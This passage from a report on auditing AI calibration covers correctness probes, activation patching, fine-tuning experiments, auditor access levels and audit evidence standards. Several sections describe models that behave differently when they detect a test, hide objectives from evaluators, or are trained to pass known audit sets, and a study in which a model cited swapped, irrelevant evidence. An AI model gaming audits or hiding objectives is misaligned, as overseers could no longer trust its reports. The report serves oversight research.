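The first eight layers were enough to remove or restore the model's ability to separate the texts. If fine-tuning had changed only the final step from activations to words, the upper layers would have determined the result. OLMo 2 gave a similar result on these summaries. However, both stitched versions of Apertus scored outside the range of the two originals, so stitching has effects of its own. Stitching shows which weights can carry the difference, but not necessarily where the model computes it.

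In activation patching from layer 14 onward, swapping the activations at the text's tokens had no effect in either model, but swapping those at the question and answer cue after the text transferred much or all of the difference. At layer 16, giving the fine-tuned Apertus the base model's activations at these later positions raised its $d'$ from −0.04 to 0.41.

In the lower layers, activations at the text tokens accounted for part of the change in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2. Fine-tuning had therefore altered how Apertus represented the text, even though probes trained on those tokens in one version scored almost as well on the other. Most of these probes already had the maximum score on textbook summaries, so they were unlikely to reveal a difference.

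### Statements with "not"

Post-training had the opposite effect when Laubrock asked whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. This test used 748 public pairs of true and false statements, and the highest possible $d'$ was 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
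| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The first four models answered much better after post-training, while their probes scored at or near the maximum both before and after. The Gemma figures are less certain because the base versions gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

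Post-training changed OLMo 2's internal representations, although an auditor who saw only this table might conclude that it had changed only how the models reported them. Laubrock copied the fine-tuned version's activations at the statement's tokens into the base model at layer 12. This alone produced 82% of the improvement, although every later layer belonged to the base model. The effect was nearly as large (75%) when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the statement itself. In Apertus, most of the improvement appeared at the positions after the statement.

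Laubrock trained a different probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. Its $d'$ rose after fine-tuning in both models, from −1.28 to 0.69 for OLMo 2 and from −1.43 to 3.05 for Apertus. Before fine-tuning, the probe's direction seems to have tracked whether a city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". The probes in the table had learned from negated statements, so they could identify the right answer both before and after fine-tuning.

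The models had the geographic facts from the start, but some used them badly when a sentence contained "not". Learning to handle "not" adds no facts about cities, but it is more than a change in style, so an audit that sorts every change into knowledge or style could not classify it well.

### Two thousand labelled examples

Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus for a possible reason the two tasks changed in opposite directions. Both datasets contained thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, but Laubrock found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. That is only a correlation, so Laubrock also changed the training data directly.

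Each training run started from the OLMo 2 base model and used the same 20,000 conversations. Some runs added 1,994 judgments of who wrote German news texts, with either correct or random labels. The table gives the $d'$ of the answers, averaged over three runs.

| Test texts | Conversations only | Random labels added | Correct labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news set | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
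| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

The correct labels greatly improved judgments of news and textbook texts but pushed judgments of chats below chance. Probes still separated the chats about as well as in the base model, with a $d'$ of 1.32 compared with 1.42.

Laubrock proposes that the model learned to rely on features that mark AI writing in news but mislead in chats. To test this, Laubrock trained a probe on news in the base model and applied it to the chats. The probe also ranked the texts the wrong way round. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on words or letter sequences predicted the answers less well, which suggests that training connected the answers to a signal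 the base model already had.

The models still learned from the labeled examples which features go with AI authorship. When outputs improve and the probe's score stays the same, an auditor can conclude that the information was already readable inside the model, but not that training taught the model nothing.

The experiment doesn't explain why the original post-training made authorship judgments worse. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone left the model close to its starting point, whereas the original post-training had lowered $d'$ to about −0.5 on newspaper segments and textbook summaries.

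Other researchers can repeat the test on negated statements but not the authorship test, because copyright and a lack of consent prevent Laubrock from sharing the authorship texts. In both tests, models classify text that someone else supplied. A calibration audit concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, which training could affect differently from its classification of supplied text.

### Training that targets confidence

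In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined a change in stated confidence itself. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant model to answer factual questions and state its confidence, using the same reward as RLCR.

In the paper's main comparison, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and average confidence fell from 87% to 40%, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The improvement in ECE was large in every evaluation, although ECE after training ranged from 0.036 to 0.133.

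Simply lowering every confidence figure could explain much of the drop in ECE, but not the whole result. If the trained model had stated 35.8% for every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.358 × 0.642, or about 0.230. The actual score was 0.166, so the new confidence figures also separated right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between stated confidence and how often repeated answers to a question were right rose from 0.18 to 0.52.

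Guo and colleagues then examined the activations at the position where the model writes its confidence figure. At each layer, they converted these into a preliminary prediction of the figure, much as MICE did for tool calls. By the final layer, the original model put most of the probability on high figures, whether its answer was right or wrong. After training, the late layers shifted probability to low figures for many of the wrong answers.

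They also compared the two versions' activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of activations have the same arrangement, even if one is rotated. CKA stayed close to 1 at every layer. They conclude that the original model already had a weak signal related to confidence, and that training sharpened the late step that turns this signal into a number.

CKA provides indirect evidence for this conclusion. Laubrock, who also used it, warns that values near 1 mean little when a test uses a few hundred examples and each activation has thousands of numbers. CKA also compares the whole arrangement of activations, so it could miss a change in the one direction that predicts errors. Correctness probes fitted before and after training would test the claim more directly.

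In the same study, the researchers trained another version to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure. The two kinds of training changed the weights by similar amounts and in similar places, but the marker training also changed the arrangement of activations in the late layers. An auditor therefore can't use the size of the weight changes to judge how far training altered a model's representations.

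The marker training raised average accuracy from 17.7% to 28.5%, but a change in answer format could account for nearly all of the gain. The grader used the final answer line, and the share of replies with one rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. If the grader marked every reply without that line as wrong, accuracy among replies that had it was about 30% before training and 29% after. The original model may have left out the line more often on hard questions, in which case training could still have improved some answers.

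### When a model learns to state its probe's score

A developer can also train a model to state a probe's score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* did this with Qwen3-14B, using its trivia-trained probe. The model produced 20 replies to each training question, and the probe scored them. The researchers then replaced the confidence in each reply with the probe's score and left the reasoning and answer unchanged.

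One reply named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the edited reply gave the same wrong answer with 66% confidence. Another language model removed replies whose wording clashed with the new number, such as "definitely true" next to 35%. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the edited replies. The fine-tuned model states its confidence without the probe.

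The table gives averages over three sets of factual questions that the researchers didn't use for training.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model after isotonic recalibration | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Model trained on unedited replies | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Model trained on the share of its sampled answers that were right | 0.227 | 0.747 |
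| Model trained on the probe's scores | 0.113 | 0.783 |

The model trained on unedited replies stayed badly calibrated, so the improvement in calibration came from the edited confidence numbers. Accuracy rose by about two percentage points with or without the edits, and the researchers attribute the gain to starting from the base version.

The share of right answers estimated the model's accuracy on each training question better than the probe did, but it worked less well as a training target. The researchers suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking more easily because the ranking comes from the model's own activations. If so, training helped the model report information it already held. But some of the improvement came from the graded answers used to fit the probe.

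Before this training, an auditor could treat a disagreement between the probe and the stated confidence as a warning. If the model stated 90% confidence and the probe gave a score of 30%, at least one of them was probably wrong. After training, the two agree because the developer trained the model to match its stated confidence to the probe's score. On the quarter of trivia answers where the original model's confidence most exceeded the probe's score, the trained model's confidence differed from that score by 0.16 on average. For a model trained to repeat the original confidence, the difference was 0.59.

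Agreement between stated confidence and a probe is then much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose each signal misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% of errors, but if one signal copies the other, both will miss 20%. The two signals are unlikely to be fully independent even in an ordinary model, and this training removes much of the independence they have.

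The trained model also copies the probe's mistakes. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's score for that answer still averaged 0.67, and the trained model's confidence stayed high too. An auditor has to check the answers against an answer key to find these errors, because they won't show up in the probe's scores or the stated confidence. More generally, a signal may stop tracking what it originally measured once developers use it as a training target.

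## What would make an internal signal acceptable as audit evidence?

An auditor who cites a probe's score asks other people to rely on it, and most of them will never see the model's activations. Assurance standards already require evidence to be sufficient and appropriate for the conclusion it supports.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) cites ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial statements, for the requirement that audit evidence be sufficient and appropriate. This means there must be enough evidence, and it must be of good enough quality, which depends on its reliability and its relevance to the conclusion.

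Having more evidence doesn't help if the evidence is irrelevant. Suppose the bank's auditor has probe scores for 50,000 answers, but the probe, like the one Kumaran and colleagues built, predicts whether the assistant will stand by its answer. The auditor could learn little from those scores about which answers are right.

Reliability depends partly on who produced the evidence. If the vendor's staff fit the probe, choose the layer and send the auditor only an AUROC, the auditor can't verify that number without examining how they got it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar distinction in business accounting, where an audit checks a company's records and assurance also examines the processes that produce them. Anyone with the answers, confidences and grades can recompute an ECE. A probe's score also depends on its training questions,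 the layer and the fitting method, so checking it requires examining more of the process.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into levels, partly borrowed from software testing. The last column of the table applies these levels to calibration.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in a calibration audit |
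|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to chosen inputs | Stated confidence, sampling agreement and abstention |
| Grey-box | Some internal quantities, such as token probabilities or certain activations | Token-probability baselines, and probes if the interface returns activations |
| De facto white-box | Freedom to run any analysis, but not to copy the weights | Probes at any layer, patching and ablation |
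| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | The same tests, on the auditor's own copy |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Checking what the developer trained the model to do |

De facto white-box access would be enough to repeat nearly all the probe experiments described earlier. The auditor would work on the vendor's machines, so the vendor would not have to hand over the weights.

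Training records matter for calibration because they should show whether a vendor has trained a model to state its probe's score, as researchers did with Qwen3-14B. An auditor might not be able to tell this from the activations.

The names of the access levels are not precise enough for a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic audit with black-box access that includes logits, the scores a model converts into token probabilities, but its glossary lists logits under grey-box access. An auditor should therefore ask for specific layers, token positions and model versions, and a specific number of queries.

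### What outside auditors get

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments of the most capable AI systems as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and rarely, if ever, received model internals or training data. The non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research had deeper access in some pilots, but as far as Brundage and colleagues knew, this was limited to testing through an interface, some unpublished documents, the models' written reasoning, model versions without the usual refusals, one staff interview and private statements from the companies.

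Evaluators also rarely had more than a few weeks, and some were allowed very few queries. Those limits affect output-based audits too. Measuring sampling agreement with ten answers to each of 1,000 questions takes 10,000 queries, and comparing two versions of a model takes 20,000.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The first takes a few weeks to a few months and gives the auditor logits and several versions of the model. That would be enough access for an output-based calibration audit, including a comparison of outputs before and after training. The second takes months and adds grey-box access, including some model internals, so it is the first level at which an auditor could expect to fit a probe. Full white-box access comes only at the third level, which would be very difficult to achieve today. The fourth is meant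 to detect active deception by the company and is not yet feasible.

The rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the next. These figures are for safety and security audits, and a calibration audit of one product could cost much less. Even so, an auditor would need to show that using a probe justifies the extra cost.

The experiments with correctness probes, including those by Cacioli and by Sarfati and colleagues, used open models or models the researchers had trained. They were research, not outside audits of commercial products. An auditor who used a probe to assess the calibration of a commercial product would go beyond the usual practice that Brundage and colleagues describe.

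### Audit laws and voluntary access

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts in 2028 and applies to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires that the auditor have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The access clause does not mention weights or activations. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

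The audit checks whether the developer follows the Act's rules on catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A bank assistant's overconfidence about fees is well outside that scope. If a developer used a probe to manage a catastrophic risk, an auditor could argue that the activations were necessary, but the Act doesn't settle this. The Act requires the audit report to describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so readers may learn whether the auditor looked at internals.

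The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license organisations to audit large developers.

A developer can also let outside evaluators work inside the company. Evaluators on site may still see only what an interface returns, so this would help with a probe only if the terms let them record activations. For now, the bank's auditor would do best to negotiate that access in the vendor contract.

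### When outputs are enough

There is a strong case for relying on outputs when the audit concerns what users see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have black-box access at a minimum, because tests of a system's outputs reflect how it behaves in practice and work whatever its internal design. An auditor can check both stated confidence and the correctness of an answer from outside. The bank could run the same test on a competitor's assistant or on next year's version, whereas it would have to refit a probe each time and might find no signal. An output test also covers the whole product, including any search tool or filter that changes an answer after the model has written it.

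Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access. The results of black-box tests depend on the inputs evaluators think to try, and a developer who knows the tests can change a model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying problem. For example, a vendor could train the bank's assistant to state lower confidence only on questions that resemble a known audit set. New questions might reveal this, but the auditor would have to choose the right ones.

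Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, in which a model escapes human oversight. Apollo is an evaluator and has an interest in wider access, but the difficulty is real. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model hiding an objective during testing can produce exactly the same outputs as a model without one. Passing more tests of the same kind doesn't rule out the hidden objective.

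They therefore want audits to include linear probes, activation patching and comparisons before and after training when the claim is that a model has no hidden objectives or doesn't deceive. They consider behavioural evidence insufficient for those claims, but sufficient for limits on bias, for robustness and for showing that a model has some capability. They also say that the study of model internals is too immature to rule out hidden objectives or deception on its own.

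The three claims that a calibration audit might make fall in different places on this division.

The claim that users see calibrated confidence is narrow enough to audit from outputs alone. The main exception is a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Even then, the auditor can grade a random sample of the answers customers received outside any test.

An auditor needs internal evidence to show that a model holds information about its errors that it doesn't report, unless another output, such as token probability, already reveals that information. This claim is easier to support than one about hidden objectives, because the auditor only has to show that the information is present. One probe can show this by predicting errors on new questions better than the best output-based predictor. The opposite claim, that the model holds no unreported information, has the difficulty that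 Seth and Sankarapu describe. A failed probe can't establish it, because a different probe might succeed.

Testing the claim that training improved a model's knowledge can require both outputs and probes. Outputs can show that the new version gets more answers right under several prompts and formats, while probes can show whether related information was already readable in the old version. Even together they may not settle whether the claim is true, because some changes, such as OLMo 2 learning to handle "not", don't fit either category.

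Seth and Sankarapu take seriously the objection that internal evidence could be as fragile as the behavioural evidence it supplements. A probe can give the same score every time and still not measure the property that matters. They reply that agreement between a probe, a patching test and a before-and-after comparison is harder to explain away than a result from any one of them.

That reply holds only if the methods would fail for different reasons. In a calibration audit, all three could rely on the same grades. If the grader marks correct answers wrong when they are in an unusual format, the probe learns to predict format, patching finds the activations that carry format, and the comparison shows that training changed format. The three results would then agree even though the methods measured format instead of knowledge.

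### Internal evidence from the wrong case

Even sound internal evidence is useful only if the people or systems writing the audit report interpret it properly. Yoo tested this with 60 passages from laws and other policy documents on AI. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote an audit report on each passage under each of ten evidence conditions, for a total of 600 reports. In each report, the model had to identify issues such as obligations and exceptions and cite its evidence.

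Every condition included the passage. "Surface evidence" added notes on the text, such as key sentences. "Internal evidence" came from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. This evidence included the words that Gemma's middle layers seemed to favour and labels from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to name. In one condition, Yoo secretly swapped in the internal evidence from another passage.

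Reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except for misuse, which measures whether a report over-interprets internal evidence, cites too much of it or relies on irrelevant parts.

| Evidence added to the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
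| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Adding internal evidence to surface evidence made the reports slightly more useful. Usefulness rose in 17 cases, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 40, while misuse rose in all 60. The rise in misuse partly results from the design, because a report without internal evidence has none to misuse. The gain in usefulness is also uncertain, because the combined package averaged about 23 items and the surface package about 3, so the extra material might have helped whatever its source.

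The results with swapped evidence are the clearest reason for caution. Of the 60 reports that used it, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The writing model could work out the right conclusion from the passage, then support it with evidence about something else. Only 3 of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. Counting citations would not have exposed the problem, because reports cited an average of 9.65 items when the internal evidence was wrong and 10.13 when it was right.

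These audits examined policy texts, not calibration. The report could be written from the passage alone, without another model's activations, whereas a probe on the bank's assistant could give direct evidence about whether its answers are right. Yoo also didn't test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. But an auditor can easily copy the swap by shuffling the probe's scores among the assistant's answers and having someone who doesn't know about the shuffle write the report again. If the conclusion stays the same, it didn't depend on the probe.

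### An evidence file for a calibration audit

Suppose the auditor wants to report that a probe detects errors by the bank's assistant that its outputs don't reveal. The table lists what another auditor would need to check that claim. Requirements marked "Earlier experiments" follow from the calibration and probe results already described, not from a published audit procedure.

| Item | What the file contains | Basis |
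|---|---|---|
| Claim | One testable sentence naming the model version, the use and the signal | Seth and Sankarapu |
| Output results | Prompts, answers, grades, ECE, Brier score, resolution and AUROC, with intervals | Earlier experiments |
| Probe training | Questions, labels, grading error rates, layer, token position and the number of probes compared | Earlier experiments |
| Baselines | Predictors built from all available outputs, the text of questions and answers, and an outside model | Earlier experiments |
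| Shuffled labels | Results of the same procedure with random labels | Earlier experiments |
| Shuffled evidence | A second report written with the wrong probe scores | Yoo |
| Held-out data | Questions under the auditor's control | Seth and Sankarapu |
| Intended use | A random sample of the bank's real questions, split by topic and language | Earlier experiments |
| Thresholds | Pass marks set before the test | Seth and Sankarapu |
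| Model match | Evidence that the tested and deployed systems have the same weights, system prompt and numerical precision | Brundage and colleagues |
| Reproduction | A second run by an independent party, published even if it fails | Seth and Sankarapu |

The shuffled-label control can reveal whether test questions leaked into the probe's training data. The auditor gives each question a random label, "right" or "wrong", and applies it to every answer to that question. A probe trained on these labels should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on new questions. If the AUROC is much higher, the probe probably learned the labels of some test questions during training.

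Seth and Sankarapu propose that someone other than the vendor set fixed minimum scores for their audits. The vendor and the auditor could agree on stricter minimums but not looser ones. A probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, a figure based on deception probes that had reached 0.96 to 0.999. That minimum doesn't suit calibration. The best of the correctness probes described earlier for factual and mathematical questions had an AUROC of 0.929, so all of them would fail, including some that predicted correctness clearly better than the model's outputs did. A probe with an AUROC of 0.96 would pass even if the outputs alone did equally well.

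A calibration audit should instead set a minimum for the probe's added value, in terms that matter to the bank. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 answers to different questions, of which 200 are wrong, and the bank's staff have time to check 200 answers. If they choose which to check using the outputs alone, they find 90 errors. If they use the outputs and the probe, they find 106. There are 24 errors that only the combined method finds and 8 that only the outputs find. The share of errors found rises by 16/200, or 8 percentage points, with a standard error of

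$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{200}\sqrt{24 + 8 - \frac{16^2}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

where *n* is the number of errors, *b* is the number that only the combined method finds and *c* is the number that only the outputs find. The 95% interval runs from about 2.6 to 13.4 points. The probe passes if the rule is that the whole interval must lie above zero, and it fails if the whole interval must lie above 5 points. An auditor who chose the rule after seeing the result could report either verdict.

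Not every audit needs all three methods that Seth and Sankarapu propose. A probe can help staff find errors even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads, so patching is necessary only if the auditor claims that the model uses it. A before-and-after comparison is necessary only for a claim about training, and it requires an earlier version of the model, which the vendor may not want to share.

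Seth and Sankarapu suggest that the second party reproduce the results by rerunning the tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps the weights sealed. Both sides would agree in advance on a limit on computing, such as one day on a single high-end chip, so that the auditor can't keep searching until it finds something. They consider probes and smaller patching tests practical for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching is not yet practical in such an environment for models above about 400 billion parameters, which could rule out patching for the largest commercial assistants.

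A vendor that knows the procedure might also train its model to pass, for example by making the probe's signal easier to read without improving anything customers see. Keeping the test questions secret makes this harder. The auditor should ask for a signed statement, backed by training records, on whether the vendor used the probe or its scores in training.

### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

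An output-based audit can test the product that customers use. A probe usually has to run on a copy of the model to which the auditor has special access, so the auditor also has to show that the copy matches the product.

Brundage and colleagues explain that the same weights can behave differently when a company changes the system prompt, the filters, the search sources or the rules that route questions between models. Providers have also switched evaluators to weaker or quantized models at busy times without telling them. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model costs less to run.

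Quantization could change a probe's verdict even when the assistant's answer stays the same. If it shifts the activations from *h* to *h* + *δ*, the probe's score before the final squeeze into a probability changes by

$$w\cdot(h+\delta) - w\cdot h = w\cdot\delta$$

A small shift in the signal may not matter for most answers, but it can move those near the cutoff from "check" to "don't check". The auditor should run the same answers at both levels of precision and report how many cross the cutoff.

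The auditor can compare the weights themselves using a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight almost certainly changes the code. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but they don't show that the vendor is using that file to answer customers.

The auditor can test the servers by sending the same prompts to the copy and the product. If a difference between them alters a share *r* of replies, the chance that at least one of *n* prompts reveals it is

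$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If a difference alters 1% of replies, an auditor who sends 300 prompts has a 95% chance of noticing it. This assumes that an unchanged model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Where the vendor's settings make replies vary, the auditor has to compare how often each reply occurs, which takes more queries. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at their second assurance level to develop statistical signatures for this purpose. They mention an early project, stampr-AI, that checks interfaces for changes in a model's "fingerprint". Hardware that signs a record of what it is running would provide stronger proof, but they place that at the fourth level.

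A match also holds only until something changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings include the conditions under which they are valid and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. The bank's file should therefore list the model version, system prompt, precision, tools and routing rules, along with the changes that require a new test. If the vendor rewrites the system prompt, the auditor can repeat the output tests without the vendor's help, but would need new activations from the vendor to recheck the probe.
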